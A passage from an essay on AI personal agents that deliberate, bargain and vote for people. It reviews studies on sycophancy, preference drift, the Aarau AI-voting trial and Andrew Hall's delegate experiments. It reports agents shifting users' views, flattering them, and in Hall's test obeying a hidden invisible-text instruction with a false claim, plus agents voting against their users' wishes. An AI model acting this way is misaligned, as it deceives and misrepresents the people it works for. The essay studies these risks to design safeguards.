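| 1 | 7.7 | 6.35 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 0.2 |

After ten rounds the user's position is near 6, though no single step was larger than 0.3. The last column shows why this would be hard to detect. A developer who regularly compared the agent's statements with the user's current views would find the agent becoming more faithful, but only because the user's views had moved.

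Drift would also make agreement easier to find. If another user begins at 2, the two users start 6 points apart but end only about 2 apart after ten rounds. Their agents could report that they had helped two opponents find common ground, but neither user would have heard any argument from the other.

The result depends on the assumptions that people move towards what they read and that nothing moves them back. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* provides some evidence for the first, from a very different task. People judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI system's answer. They changed their answer in about 33% of the trials where the system's answer differed from theirs, and in 0.3% of those where it matched. People probably change their minds less easily about politics than about pictures of faces.

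Users also have friends, newspapers and experiences of their own. If these pull the user a tenth of the way back towards 8 each round, the drift stops at 6.5. If they pull the user three tenths of the way back, it stops at 7.25. So someone with settled reasons for a view may hardly drift, while someone who thinks about the question only when the agent emails could drift most of the way.

An old profile can be useful here. If the agent keeps working from the original 8 instead of the user's latest answer, it keeps giving 6.5, and the user's answer never falls below that. Constantly updating the profile therefore makes it less likely to become outdated, but more likely to record the agent's own influence as the user's opinion.

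### Providers whose interests differ from the user's

The company that supplies an agent may want something its user doesn't. It might want people to use the agent more or buy from its partners, or it might prefer a particular law. The writing experiments suggest that the company could influence users' views without their noticing, but they don't show that any company has done so with personal agents.

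Krier's answer is competition. He expects the barriers to switching agents to fall towards zero, so that users quickly identify and abandon what he calls "parasitic" agents. Some of the evidence on flattery supports him. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and saw no clear trend towards more sycophancy. Companies apparently have little to gain from making their models much more flattering.

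But people may still like the present amount of sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Competition also can't correct a slant that users don't see, and it may favor one that they enjoy. Röttger and colleagues made a model exaggerate people's views less, but people then chose its text less often. A company that sold a more faithful agent might lose customers to a company whose agent made them sound impressive.

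Switching agents may also become harder over time. An agent that has learned about its user for three years is hard to replace unless the user can take the profile along. Krier wants users to have complete control over their profiles, which would help if that control includes the right to transfer them to another agent.

He also describes a case in which somebody else openly pays to influence the agent. A health insurer offers a customer a lower premium if her agent discourages her from buying sugary food. If she understands the offer and can end it, this is a bargain and doesn't distort what she wants. The agent would distort what she wants if it later told a public consultation that she favours a sugar tax, based only on the fact that she has been buying less sugar.

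### What an absent user misses

An agent might avoid all these faults and still leave its user worse off. Low and colleagues note that a central justification for deliberation is that it transforms people's preferences through an exchange of reasons, and doesn't merely add them up. On Habermolt, most of that exchange happens while the user is away. The argument against delegation runs as follows:

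1. Deliberation is valuable because it changes the people who take part.
2. It changes only those people.
3. A user whose agent deliberates does not take part.
4. The user therefore loses what makes deliberation valuable.

Deliberation sometimes changes people, and not only by changing their votes. In the Habermas Machine trial, participants said in most rounds that their view had stayed the same, but they may still have come to understand their opponents better or learned to argue their own case. Deliberation can also have other benefits, such as producing a better rule about noise. Tom benefits from a better rule whether or not he attended the meeting, so he loses at most part of the value of deliberation by not attending.

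It is less certain that only participants change their minds. Tom might be convinced by an argument in his agent's report. Low and colleagues allow for this, but say that existing platforms provide no way to distinguish such an effect from the influence of other reading or the passage of time. Reading may also be a poor substitute for taking part. In one part of the Habermas Machine trial, people who only read and rated each other's opinions moved no closer together.

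Whether Tom takes part depends on what his agent asks of him. He takes part a little if it sends him one strong objection from Marta and waits for his answer, but not if it only sends him the final result.

Defenders of delegation can accept all this and reply that most people now don't take part in any deliberation, since citizens' assemblies and similar forums reach only a small fraction of the public. Someone who was never going to attend loses nothing when an agent goes instead, and may gain a little from the agent's report.

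This reply works for the forty discussions Tom would never have joined, but not for the conversation he would have had with Marta on the stairs, which is also deliberation, though nobody organised it. If their agents settle the matter overnight, each gets an acceptable arrangement, but neither finds out what the other's life is like. Marta might have changed her mind if she had seen how tired he was.

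No trial has measured how often agents replace such conversations. The study of sycophantic chatbots gives some reason for concern, since people who used one reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions than people who used a neutral one. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the person they discussed more or consider that person's perspective less, so turning against others may not explain the lower satisfaction.

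### Agora: using AI to practise finding agreement

AI can also help people to do more of the work themselves. *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name in which a student writes a policy and tries to win over 90 people. The 90 are real Americans who talked to an AI interviewer about their lives, the minimum wage, and whether companies should hire at home or abroad. A language model predicts from each interview how strongly that person would support the student's draft, and a cartoon portrait of them appears at that point on a line from 0% to 100%. The portraits move after each revision. The student can click on a portrait to hear a recording, about a minute long, of that person explaining their view.

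In a trial with 44 university students, a control group used the same drafting tool but saw only anonymous icons on the line, which showed how many people disagreed but not who they were or why. Students with the full version rated their understanding of other people's views at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.72 in the control group. Their policies were also more likely to acknowledge opposing views, averaging 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31. The policies were not clearly more specific or better justified.

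Both groups reached about the same predicted support, roughly 70% to 75%. One student without the recordings did so by "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning" of the policy. Another, who had the recordings, realised that some people worried about racism in hiring while others wanted to put their own community first, and that these concerns were compatible. A measure of support alone would not show this difference, and it has the same limitation when personal agents vote for a vague statement.

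The study is small, and its main result is the students' own opinion of how well they understood others. People who had heard others' reasons would probably feel they understood them better. The researchers didn't test whether the students later argued more constructively with real opponents, or ask the 90 interviewees whether they would support the policies. They checked the model's predictions only against the interviewees' votes on the two original questions, which it predicted correctly 82% of the time.

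Ravi and colleagues intend Agora to prepare students for meeting other people, not to replace those meetings. It doesn't save students time, since the task took 30 to 45 minutes. A personal agent could use the same idea on a smaller scale. With Marta's permission, Tom's agent could play him a minute of her explaining why she practises before it makes her an offer.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

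Researchers have tested warnings more thoroughly than most other remedies, with poor results. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Those who saw it trusted the chatbot slightly less, but they were just as convinced they were right and no more willing to make up with the other person.

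In an experiment with 669 writers, Röttger and colleagues warned some of them that the model's text could introduce unwelcome distortions, such as making their opinions seem more extreme. Those writers were not reliably more likely to edit the text, or less likely to prefer it, than writers who saw no warning. In a study of biased sentence completion, warning people before or after they wrote made no difference either. A warning that an agent may misrepresent its user is therefore unlikely to help much.

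Changing the agent's output works better. Röttger and colleagues first told the model to preserve the writer's position, which had no clear effect. They then had it write several drafts and trained two other models to predict how extreme each draft, and the writer's own text, would seem to readers. Choosing the draft whose predicted extremeness was closest to that of the writer's text cut the exaggeration by 55%. But it also made the drafts seem less clear and less confident, and people preferred the model's text to their own in 49% of cases, down from 59%.

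Each entry in a user's profile could record what the user said, when, and in answer to which question, though nobody seems to have tested this simple proposal. The agent could then ask again before using an old entry in anything important. Low and colleagues want profiles to consist of separate items, so that users can trace which item led to which statement. If the agent also kept old entries instead of overwriting them, it could show a user that her answer was 8 in January and is 6 now, and ask her what changed her mind.

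Low and colleagues also suggest that users who correct something should say whether the agent got it wrong or they have changed their minds. If Tom never disliked music, the agent should correct every statement in which it said he did. If he has stopped disliking it, the old statements were true when made, but the agent should withdraw any that still count in an open vote. The answers would also give researchers a record of how often people change their minds after reading their agents' reports. The proposal is untested, and it depends on users bothering to make corrections. Someone whose preferences have drifted without her noticing would choose neither answer, or would sincerely say that she had changed her mind.

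A better interview might help more, because the user wouldn't have to spot the problem first. Low and colleagues propose that the agent look for gaps and contradictions in the profile and ask about them. For example, Tom's agent might point out that he called Saturday noise harmless in March but asked for quiet Saturdays last week, and ask which to follow. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest that a chatbot should help people think by asking questions instead of immediately taking their side. Neither group has tested this, but some indirect evidence supports it. Habermolt's agents wrote more distinctive opinions after an interview on the topic, and the more candid chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' experiments mentioned the other person more often.

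Such questions can also influence the answer. An agent that challenges Tom only when he departs from the model default would speed up the drift while appearing thorough. A developer could test for this influence by having the agent present the same contradiction to two groups of users, mentioning the older statement first to one group and the newer one first to the other. The developer would then check whether the groups resolve it differently.

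## When delegation would help democratic deliberation

Personal agents can misrepresent people, but existing procedures also leave many people out. If a town settles its noise rule at a meeting on a Tuesday evening, a nurse who works nights has no say in it, and even an agent with a patchy profile might get her a better rule. Delegation doesn't have to be perfect, only better than what people have now. The case that it would be better rests on six premises:

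1. Deliberation improves collective decisions.
2. People deliberate too little because they lack the time.
3. Agents can speak for people well enough.
4. The agents' result keeps what made deliberation valuable.
5. Users authorise their agents and can correct them.
6. All users stand on an equal footing.

There is fairly good evidence that deliberation helps. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) reviews studies of organised forums in which people learned facts, moderated their views and became more willing to accept decisions they had opposed. But most of these benefits are changes in the people who took part, so they are better evidence for attending a forum than for sending an agent.

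People do little deliberating. Kosters's *AI and the Cost of Democratic Coordination* cites figures showing that only 9% of Americans went to a public meeting about a local issue in the year to September 2023. In 97 Massachusetts towns, people at planning meetings were more likely than others to be older, to be male and to own their homes. Some voters already use AI to save time. The Present Age's *Trusting Chatbots with Our Ballots (At the Worst Possible Moment)* describes a New York Times report about a man in Baltimore who once spent about 20 hours researching a ballot, but needed only one hour when a chatbot summarised the candidates for him.

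Lack of time may not be the main obstacle to taking part, though. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, asked 1,850 Germans how interested they would be in joining a deliberation. Income, education and the number of young children at home made no detectable difference. People were more interested if they followed politics or enjoyed hard thinking. The session was hypothetical, and time probably matters more when people have to turn up. But people who find politics dull are unlikely to spend time briefing an agent about it.

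### Fishkin's trilemma

The political scientist James Fishkin argued that democracies struggle to achieve three goals at once, which Tessler and colleagues describe as political equality (everyone's voice or vote counts the same), inclusion (as many people as possible take part) and deliberation (people think the issue through). Familiar procedures tend to achieve two of the three.

| Procedure | Equality | Inclusion | Deliberation |
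|---|---|---|---|
| Mass vote | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open online forum | No | Yes | Yes |
| Organised discussion in a small sample of citizens | Yes | No | Yes |

Much of the difficulty is the time it takes for everyone to speak. If 1,000 residents of a housing estate each spoke for three minutes, the meeting would last 50 hours. Their agents could read everyone's contribution almost instantly, so supporters of delegation think it can secure inclusion without giving up the other two goals.

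Whether delegation would help democratic deliberation depends on who counts as taking part. If everyone with an agent counts, a housing estate could include 1,000 people in a decision, but most of them wouldn't have thought about the question, which is also the weakness of a mass vote. If only users who read and answer their agents' reports count, inclusion may be no wider than at an ordinary meeting. Delegation has most to offer people with only ten minutes to spare. They can't do much at a meeting in that time, but an agent could use it to ask them about the one point on which the discussion has stalled.

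Agents might also make discussions more equal, because meetings favour people who speak well. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) reports a test of European Parliament and United Nations documents in which between 92% and 96% of the sentences needed simplifying for migrants, older people and people with intellectual disabilities. A language model can simplify such sentences, and can also turn somebody's story about a sleepless night into the kind of argument that officials take seriously. This would help people who now stay silent, provided that the agent doesn't change their point.

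### Krier's case for personal advocates

Krier imagines every citizen with an AI advocate that can communicate detailed preferences to millions of other agents, for example that its user will tolerate loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday. Elections and consultations can't collect such detail.

His argument is most persuasive when a harm is spread across many people. Suppose a factory wants to increase its emissions. Each of 10,000 residents loses too little to make organising worthwhile, while the factory can easily afford a lawyer. If the residents' agents could find one another immediately, they could name a joint price for accepting the emissions, as a trade union does for wages. Similarly, a billionaire who wanted a public beach for a private party would have to make an open offer to everyone who would lose access. He could still try to bribe an official, but people could compare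 the result with what an open offer would have cost him.

Agents have already helped people discover shared wishes, though in much easier circumstances. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes a trial in June 2026 at a month-long gathering in California. One participant told an agent that a trip to the coast would be fun, and the agent mentioned this to other people's agents. Someone who heard about it that way eventually set up a group.

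The residents near the factory need to hold a binding vote among themselves, not just talk, before their coalition can bargain with anyone. If the coalition can't bind its members, the factory may pay some residents and then face demands from others. If every member has to consent to the price, the deal will probably fail for the same reason as the one with the hundred homeowners.

Krier would settle delivery routes by bargaining and community values by equal votes, but his examples show how hard it is to decide which method to use for a given question. He lists neighbourhood character among the matters for equal votes, yet in his example of an ugly building, the developer buys the homeowners' agreement.

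To keep poor people from losing out, he suggests that governments issue "agent vouchers", modelled on Sweden's school vouchers. They would be generous for political decisions, healthcare and education, but wouldn't cover a quarrel about garage parking. Or everyone could receive the same basic amount of computing and use it as they liked, so officials wouldn't have to decide which purposes are essential. He thinks a mixture of the two might work best.

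Either scheme guarantees a minimum without making people equal. Swedish schools that accept vouchers aren't allowed to charge parents extra fees, but Krier doesn't propose stopping rich users from buying more computing than their voucher covers. In bargaining, the better agent can then win better terms, as in Project Deal. Each person still has one vote when a group votes, but a wealthy group's agents could write more proposals and test which wording works best on everyone else's agents.

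### Starting rights and broken promises

One of Krier's several objections to his own proposal is that the rights people start with can decide the outcome. Suppose a bar could earn an extra 400 euros a month by playing music on its terrace, and a pensioner with 30 euros a month to spare lives upstairs. If the bar has a right to play, she can offer it at most 30 euros to stop, so the music continues. If she has a right to quiet, she may well refuse 400 euros because she would rather sleep, and then there is no music. Economists would call both outcomes efficient, since whoever holds the right would refuse the most the other could offer for it.

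People also tend to demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. As a result, who has something at the start matters even between people who are equally rich. Krier leaves open whether agents should correct for this tendency or represent their users as they are.

Krier replies that courts have developed most of these rights over centuries, and that democratic politics should change them where necessary. He concedes that politics is slow and often captured by special interests, but expects agents to improve it. This reply is good enough for the bar, because most towns already have a noise law. On more basic questions it is circular, because the agents' bargains are fair only if politics has distributed rights fairly, and Krier relies on agents to repair politics. People would therefore need a way to settle basic rights that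 doesn't depend on the agents already being trustworthy.

Krier also considers an objection from the economist Daron Acemoglu, that rulers can break their promises. A government might promise residents under a new flight path twenty years of compensation, then cancel it after the next election. Krier answers that if agents negotiate in public, such a breach would be easier to see and more politically damaging, and that automated audits would make corruption riskier. That would help in a country with a free press and competitive elections, but much less where the government also controls the audits.

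### Helping citizens deliberate for themselves

Enríquez and colleagues want citizens to deliberate for themselves, writing the arguments and reaching the conclusions. They mainly criticise liquid democracy, in which people pass their votes to other people, who may pass them on. But they also want AI to help citizens express and understand views "rather than speaking on their behalf", which rules out much of what a personal agent does. In their proposal, AI systems would prompt people to reflect, summarise thousands of contributions, translate and moderate.

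Some results are encouraging. In an experiment by Enríquez, a language model asked people to explain the arguments for their own position, without supplying any arguments itself. Their positions became less extreme, and they felt just as much in control as participants in the other conditions. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports a trial of an AI voter guide with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Compared with people who used their usual sources, those who used the guide reported a stronger intention to vote and chose candidates closer to their own policy preferences, while still making the choice themselves.

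Enríquez and colleagues also cite an experiment in which passing votes to other people worked worse than either having everyone vote or letting people abstain. People found it hard to judge who would make a good delegate, and influence became concentrated among a few people. This result doesn't transfer directly to personal agents, which are supposed to follow their users' opinions. However, if thousands of agents run on the same model and fall back on its default when their user profiles contain little information, the effect could be much the same as giving all those votes to one person.

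The proposal's main limitation is that it saves organisers more time than it saves citizens. A platform can add another participant with little extra work for organisers, but that participant still has to read and think. Enríquez and colleagues insist on this because they believe that understanding other people loses its value when it is sped up. They are probably right about citizens who would take part with some help, but they have less to offer citizens who would not take part even with help.

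### What the public thinks of AI in deliberation

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also tested whether using AI would put people off. Each respondent read a description of six tasks in running a deliberation, such as checking facts or summarising contributions. The description randomly assigned three tasks to AI and three to humans. When AI did the task, there were small drops in people's interest in taking part (0.30 points, or about 0.15 standard deviations) and in their rating of the discussion's quality (0.29 points, or about 0.22 standard deviations).

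The penalty varied greatly with attitudes to AI. It was greater for people who saw AI as risky and smaller for people who expected benefits from it, used it often or thought it could develop human qualities. The researchers' estimates imply that the penalty disappears for someone about two thirds of a standard deviation more favourable than average on all four counts. Inviting people to an AI-assisted discussion may therefore attract AI enthusiasts and put off sceptics, which would be a particular problem if the topic were AI.

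People were particularly wary of AI that summarised or organised arguments, the kind of help researchers tend to recommend. They were much less wary of AI that checked facts. Their opinions might improve with experience, since participants in the Habermas Machine trial liked its statements.

The survey concerned AI that helps to run a discussion, so it doesn't measure what people think of agents that speak for them. People evidently want AI to help them more than they want it to replace them. Kosters quotes an international survey in which 58% of participants trusted chatbots more than elected representatives, but only 37% thought AI could make better decisions for them than government representatives. Most of Anthis and colleagues' participants would rather have taken part themselves.

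### Voting for people who stay at home

To widen inclusion, agents have to work for people who now abstain. *Generative AI Voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) tested this with data from the 2023 participatory budget in Aarau, Switzerland, in which residents decided how the city would spend part of its money. The researchers used survey answers to identify voters with little political engagement, low trust or weak digital skills, who resemble people likely to abstain. They then replaced these voters' ballots with votes that language models cast based on a description of each person.

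The models were poor at reproducing individual ballots. A model and a person made the same comparison between two options 82% of the time in US elections with two candidates, but only 5% of the time in the real Aarau vote, which had many projects to choose from.

The overall results were much closer, especially when the researchers used proportional rules to choose the winners. Cities usually fund the project with the most support, then the next, until the money runs out. Under two proportional rules, results from the models' ballots matched the human result 69% of the time on average, about 31% higher than under the usual rule. Part of that advantage arose because proportional rules tend to fund more projects. The advantage shrank to 21% when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners.

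One of these rules is the method of equal shares, which Aarau used. An example shows why it can work despite the models' mistakes. Suppose 100 residents have 10,000 euros to spend. Sixty want to resurface two streets at 5,000 euros each, and forty want a playground for 3,000 euros. The usual rule would fund both streets, leaving nothing for the playground.

Equal shares gives each resident control of 100 euros. The playground's 40 supporters have 4,000 euros between them, which is enough to pay for it, and the other 60 residents have 6,000, which is enough for one street. If twenty of the playground's supporters stay at home, each of the 80 remaining voters controls 125 euros. The twenty supporters who do vote then have only 2,500 euros, and the playground fails. If agents vote on behalf of the twenty absentees, and fifteen vote correctly while five choose the streets, the playground has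 35 supporters with 3,500 euros and wins again. Under the usual rule the agents would have changed nothing, because the playground loses even if everybody votes.

Majumdar and colleagues found something similar in Aarau. When people with low engagement stayed away, whole projects that they favoured dropped out of the result, and the models' votes brought some of them back. Having models vote for these people worked better than having them vote for a random set of absentees. The published version, *Generative AI voting* (2026), extends the analysis from 306 elections to 363 and reaches the same conclusion.

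The study used old models, such as GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model, and current ones might do better. But newer models won't solve the study's main problem, which is that its "abstainers" had voted and answered a detailed survey. The models' accuracy fell most when the researchers withheld what people had said about the kinds of project they liked. A city doesn't have this information about most people who never vote. Five residents in the example also had agents that voted for streets they didn't want, which would matter to them even though the total came out right. And if the city built these models without asking anyone, the models would simulate residents but wouldn't be their agents.

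### Hall's delegate and his students' legislature

Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, built an agent for himself and described it in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, published by his research lab, Free Systems. He explained his views on corporate governance to Claude Opus 4.5 and gave it a contentious proposal from Microsoft's shareholders. The agent recommended the vote he would have cast, for the reasons he would have given. Hall then hid an instruction in the proposal, using characters that people can't see but a language model can read. The instruction included a false claim that large investors supported the proposal, and the agent changed its vote. Hall needed about ten minutes to find this attack.

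Models often detect hidden text, but open persuasion can work too. Hall built another agent to imitate ISS, a firm that advises investors how to vote. Once he found the right instructions, it agreed with ISS on over 90% of 35 proposals. The agent changed its vote on a proposal to Disney after he added a section describing the subject as a priority for investors. He expects campaigners to start writing ballot measures for the models that will read them. If three companies supplied most agents, a campaign would only need to learn what persuades three models.

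For a class experiment, thirty Stanford students voted on ten shareholder proposals. Each then trained an agent, without knowing that the agent would vote on the same proposals. According to Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us*, the agents matched 62% of their users' votes, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This makes letting agents vote alone worrying, although these agents ran on Anthropic's small Haiku model.

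Two of the thirty agents had perfect scores. If every agent had been right 62% of the time, this would happen in only about 3% of such classes, so those two were probably better than the rest. One student had told her agent to ask the questions it expected her to find hardest, and the other had asked his to challenge his answers. Both techniques are promising, but two students are too few to show that they work.

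A week later the agents met in a mock legislature. They had 100 tokens each, which they could use to buy one another's votes on three divisive proposals. The students could watch but not intervene. One agent sold its vote on the issue its user cared least about and spent the tokens on the other two, which the user thought he would have wanted. Another voted against its user's wishes every time, and a third gave way on the proposal its user cared about most. Many agents paid for votes they already had.

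The agents knew something about how their users would vote, but not what their users would trade or refuse to concede. Hall adds that the tokens were worthless, so the results are weak evidence of how agents would behave with real stakes. In an earlier simulation without users, his agents spent twelve sessions expanding their constitution from under 200 words to almost 10,000 and passed hardly any policy.

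### Conditions for delegating

If the case for delegation depends on six premises, an organiser can turn most of them into requirements. The simplest requirement is to keep an equally good way to take part without an agent. This protects people who distrust AI and prevents delegation from replacing discussions that would have happened anyway.

Agents should also have to show that they can predict a user's views before they act for that user. Hall's method is easy to copy. The user answers ten questions in private, the agent predicts the answers, and the user sees the score. Ten questions give only a rough measure of accuracy, because an agent that is right 80% of the time will still get six or fewer about once in eight tests. But a user whose agent scores four will at least know not to let it vote. The agent should also bring the user the best objection it has met and ask for an answer, to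 keep some of what makes deliberation valuable.

Human ratification means that an agent's agreements don't count until its user approves them. At the gathering in California, 82 AI personas divided a community fund of $10,000 among proposals that included 3D-printing supplies and a hat made from old fishing nets. The residents had helped write their personas' principles, but they didn't confirm the final allocation. Cosmos Institute concedes that more serious decisions would need such confirmation, and ways to correct, withdraw and appeal.

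In the same trial, asking people to ratify their agents' agreements slowed the process and changed the result. When agents arranged introductions between participants, successful negotiations took a median of 4.9 seconds, but it took a median of 20 hours for both people to say yes. Of the 572 introductions that agents put to people, only 147 led to a conversation. People may have rejected the others or never looked at them, and in either case it would have been wrong to treat the agents' agreement as theirs. If a user doesn't answer, the organiser should record an abstention. This loses some of the inclusion that delegation is meant to provide, but it avoids counting votes that users may not have wanted.

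Users can also start approving things out of habit, as the small number of corrections on Habermolt suggests. An organiser could therefore ask for fewer approvals. Each request should show what the user gains and gives up, and should be as easy to refuse as to accept.

For users to negotiate as equals, each person must have only one agent, and public money should pay for one good enough to compete. For a binding vote, the organiser could go further and run every agent on the same model with the same amount of computing. This would prevent rich users from buying an advantage, but one hidden instruction could then fool everyone's agent. Letting users choose among several approved models would reduce that risk but make users somewhat less equal.

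A public record should contain the exact text the agents read, the arguments they made and the final count, so that others can look for hidden instructions like Hall's. The record should not show how each person's agent voted, since neighbours or employers might put pressure on people. Even a private receipt is risky, because a user could show it to someone who had paid for the vote. Ordinary elections avoid this by giving voters no proof of how they voted. But users need some way to check their agents, so the safest arrangement is for the agent to prepare a ballot and the user to cast it in secret.

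Users should be able to dismiss their agent or change its position at any time before the result is final. After that, letting a withdrawal undo the decision would make it worthless to everyone else, but an organiser could set a date for reviewing the decision.

### A neighbourhood noise rule

Tom and Marta's building has thirty households. If each spoke for three minutes, a meeting would take an hour and a half, so they could all meet. Agents would be most useful before the meeting, when they could find out who works nights, who has a baby and who would accept music on Saturdays, then draft two or three possible rules. Somebody who couldn't attend could send a position she had approved.

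The residents themselves should discuss the drafts, vote, and try the winning rule for three months. Marta and Tom could still let their agents arrange an exception between themselves, such as swapping a Saturday evening for the parking space, if it didn't disturb anyone else. Most of the conditions are easy to meet here because the residents know how well they sleep, can start from the existing house rules, and can reverse a mistake within weeks.

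On the estate with 1,000 residents, a meeting of everyone is impossible, so delegation is more useful. The agents could exchange arguments first, and the residents could then vote on a short list. A resident with strong feelings could attend an open meeting instead.

### A participatory budget

When a city offers sixty projects to choose from, most people will never read about all of them. Their agents could read everything and suggest a ballot. A poor choice might leave the city without a bench or a bicycle rack, but it wouldn't take away anyone's rights. This is probably the best of the three cases for delegation. The results from Aarau also support using a proportional rule, because it gives smaller groups something even when some of their agents make mistakes.

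The match of only 5% on individual ballots gives residents good reason to check the agent's choices before their ballots count. The agent could show its five suggested projects, the strongest one it left out and why. It should also show whether its choices change when it reads the projects in a different order, because *LLM Voting*, by Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, found that presentation order influenced how language models voted.

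Some residents will appoint an agent but never confirm a ballot. The city could count the confirmed ballots first, then check whether adding the unconfirmed ones would change the winners. If so, it could extend the deadline and remind those residents that their votes might decide whether the playground gets built. The city would learn where low turnout mattered without spending money based on a prediction of how people would vote.

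### A constitutional question

The case for delegation is weak in almost every respect when a country is deciding whether to write a right to abortion into its constitution. Such questions arise rarely, so lack of time is a poor reason for not asking people directly. Many voters have no settled view for an agent to learn, and the model's default view could fill the gap in millions of profiles. A mistake could last for decades. The decision also fixes the rights from which later bargains start, so Krier's market can't settle it.

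Having citizens ratify the text would not solve this problem, because the agents that negotiated it would already have decided which options citizens could consider. Enríquez and colleagues' rule of keeping AI at arm's length from formal decisions makes sense here, even if it seems too strict for minor decisions, such as one about a bicycle rack.

Countries can also handle the trilemma by dividing the work. Before Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion, an assembly of 99 citizens heard evidence and discussed the question over several weekends. The referendum then included the whole electorate, but most voters had not taken part in the assembly's discussions. Personal agents could help these voters deliberate before the vote. An agent could interview its user, point out where two of her answers conflict, and show her the argument that changed the minds of assembly members who had started out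 with her opinion. She would then fill in the ballot herself.
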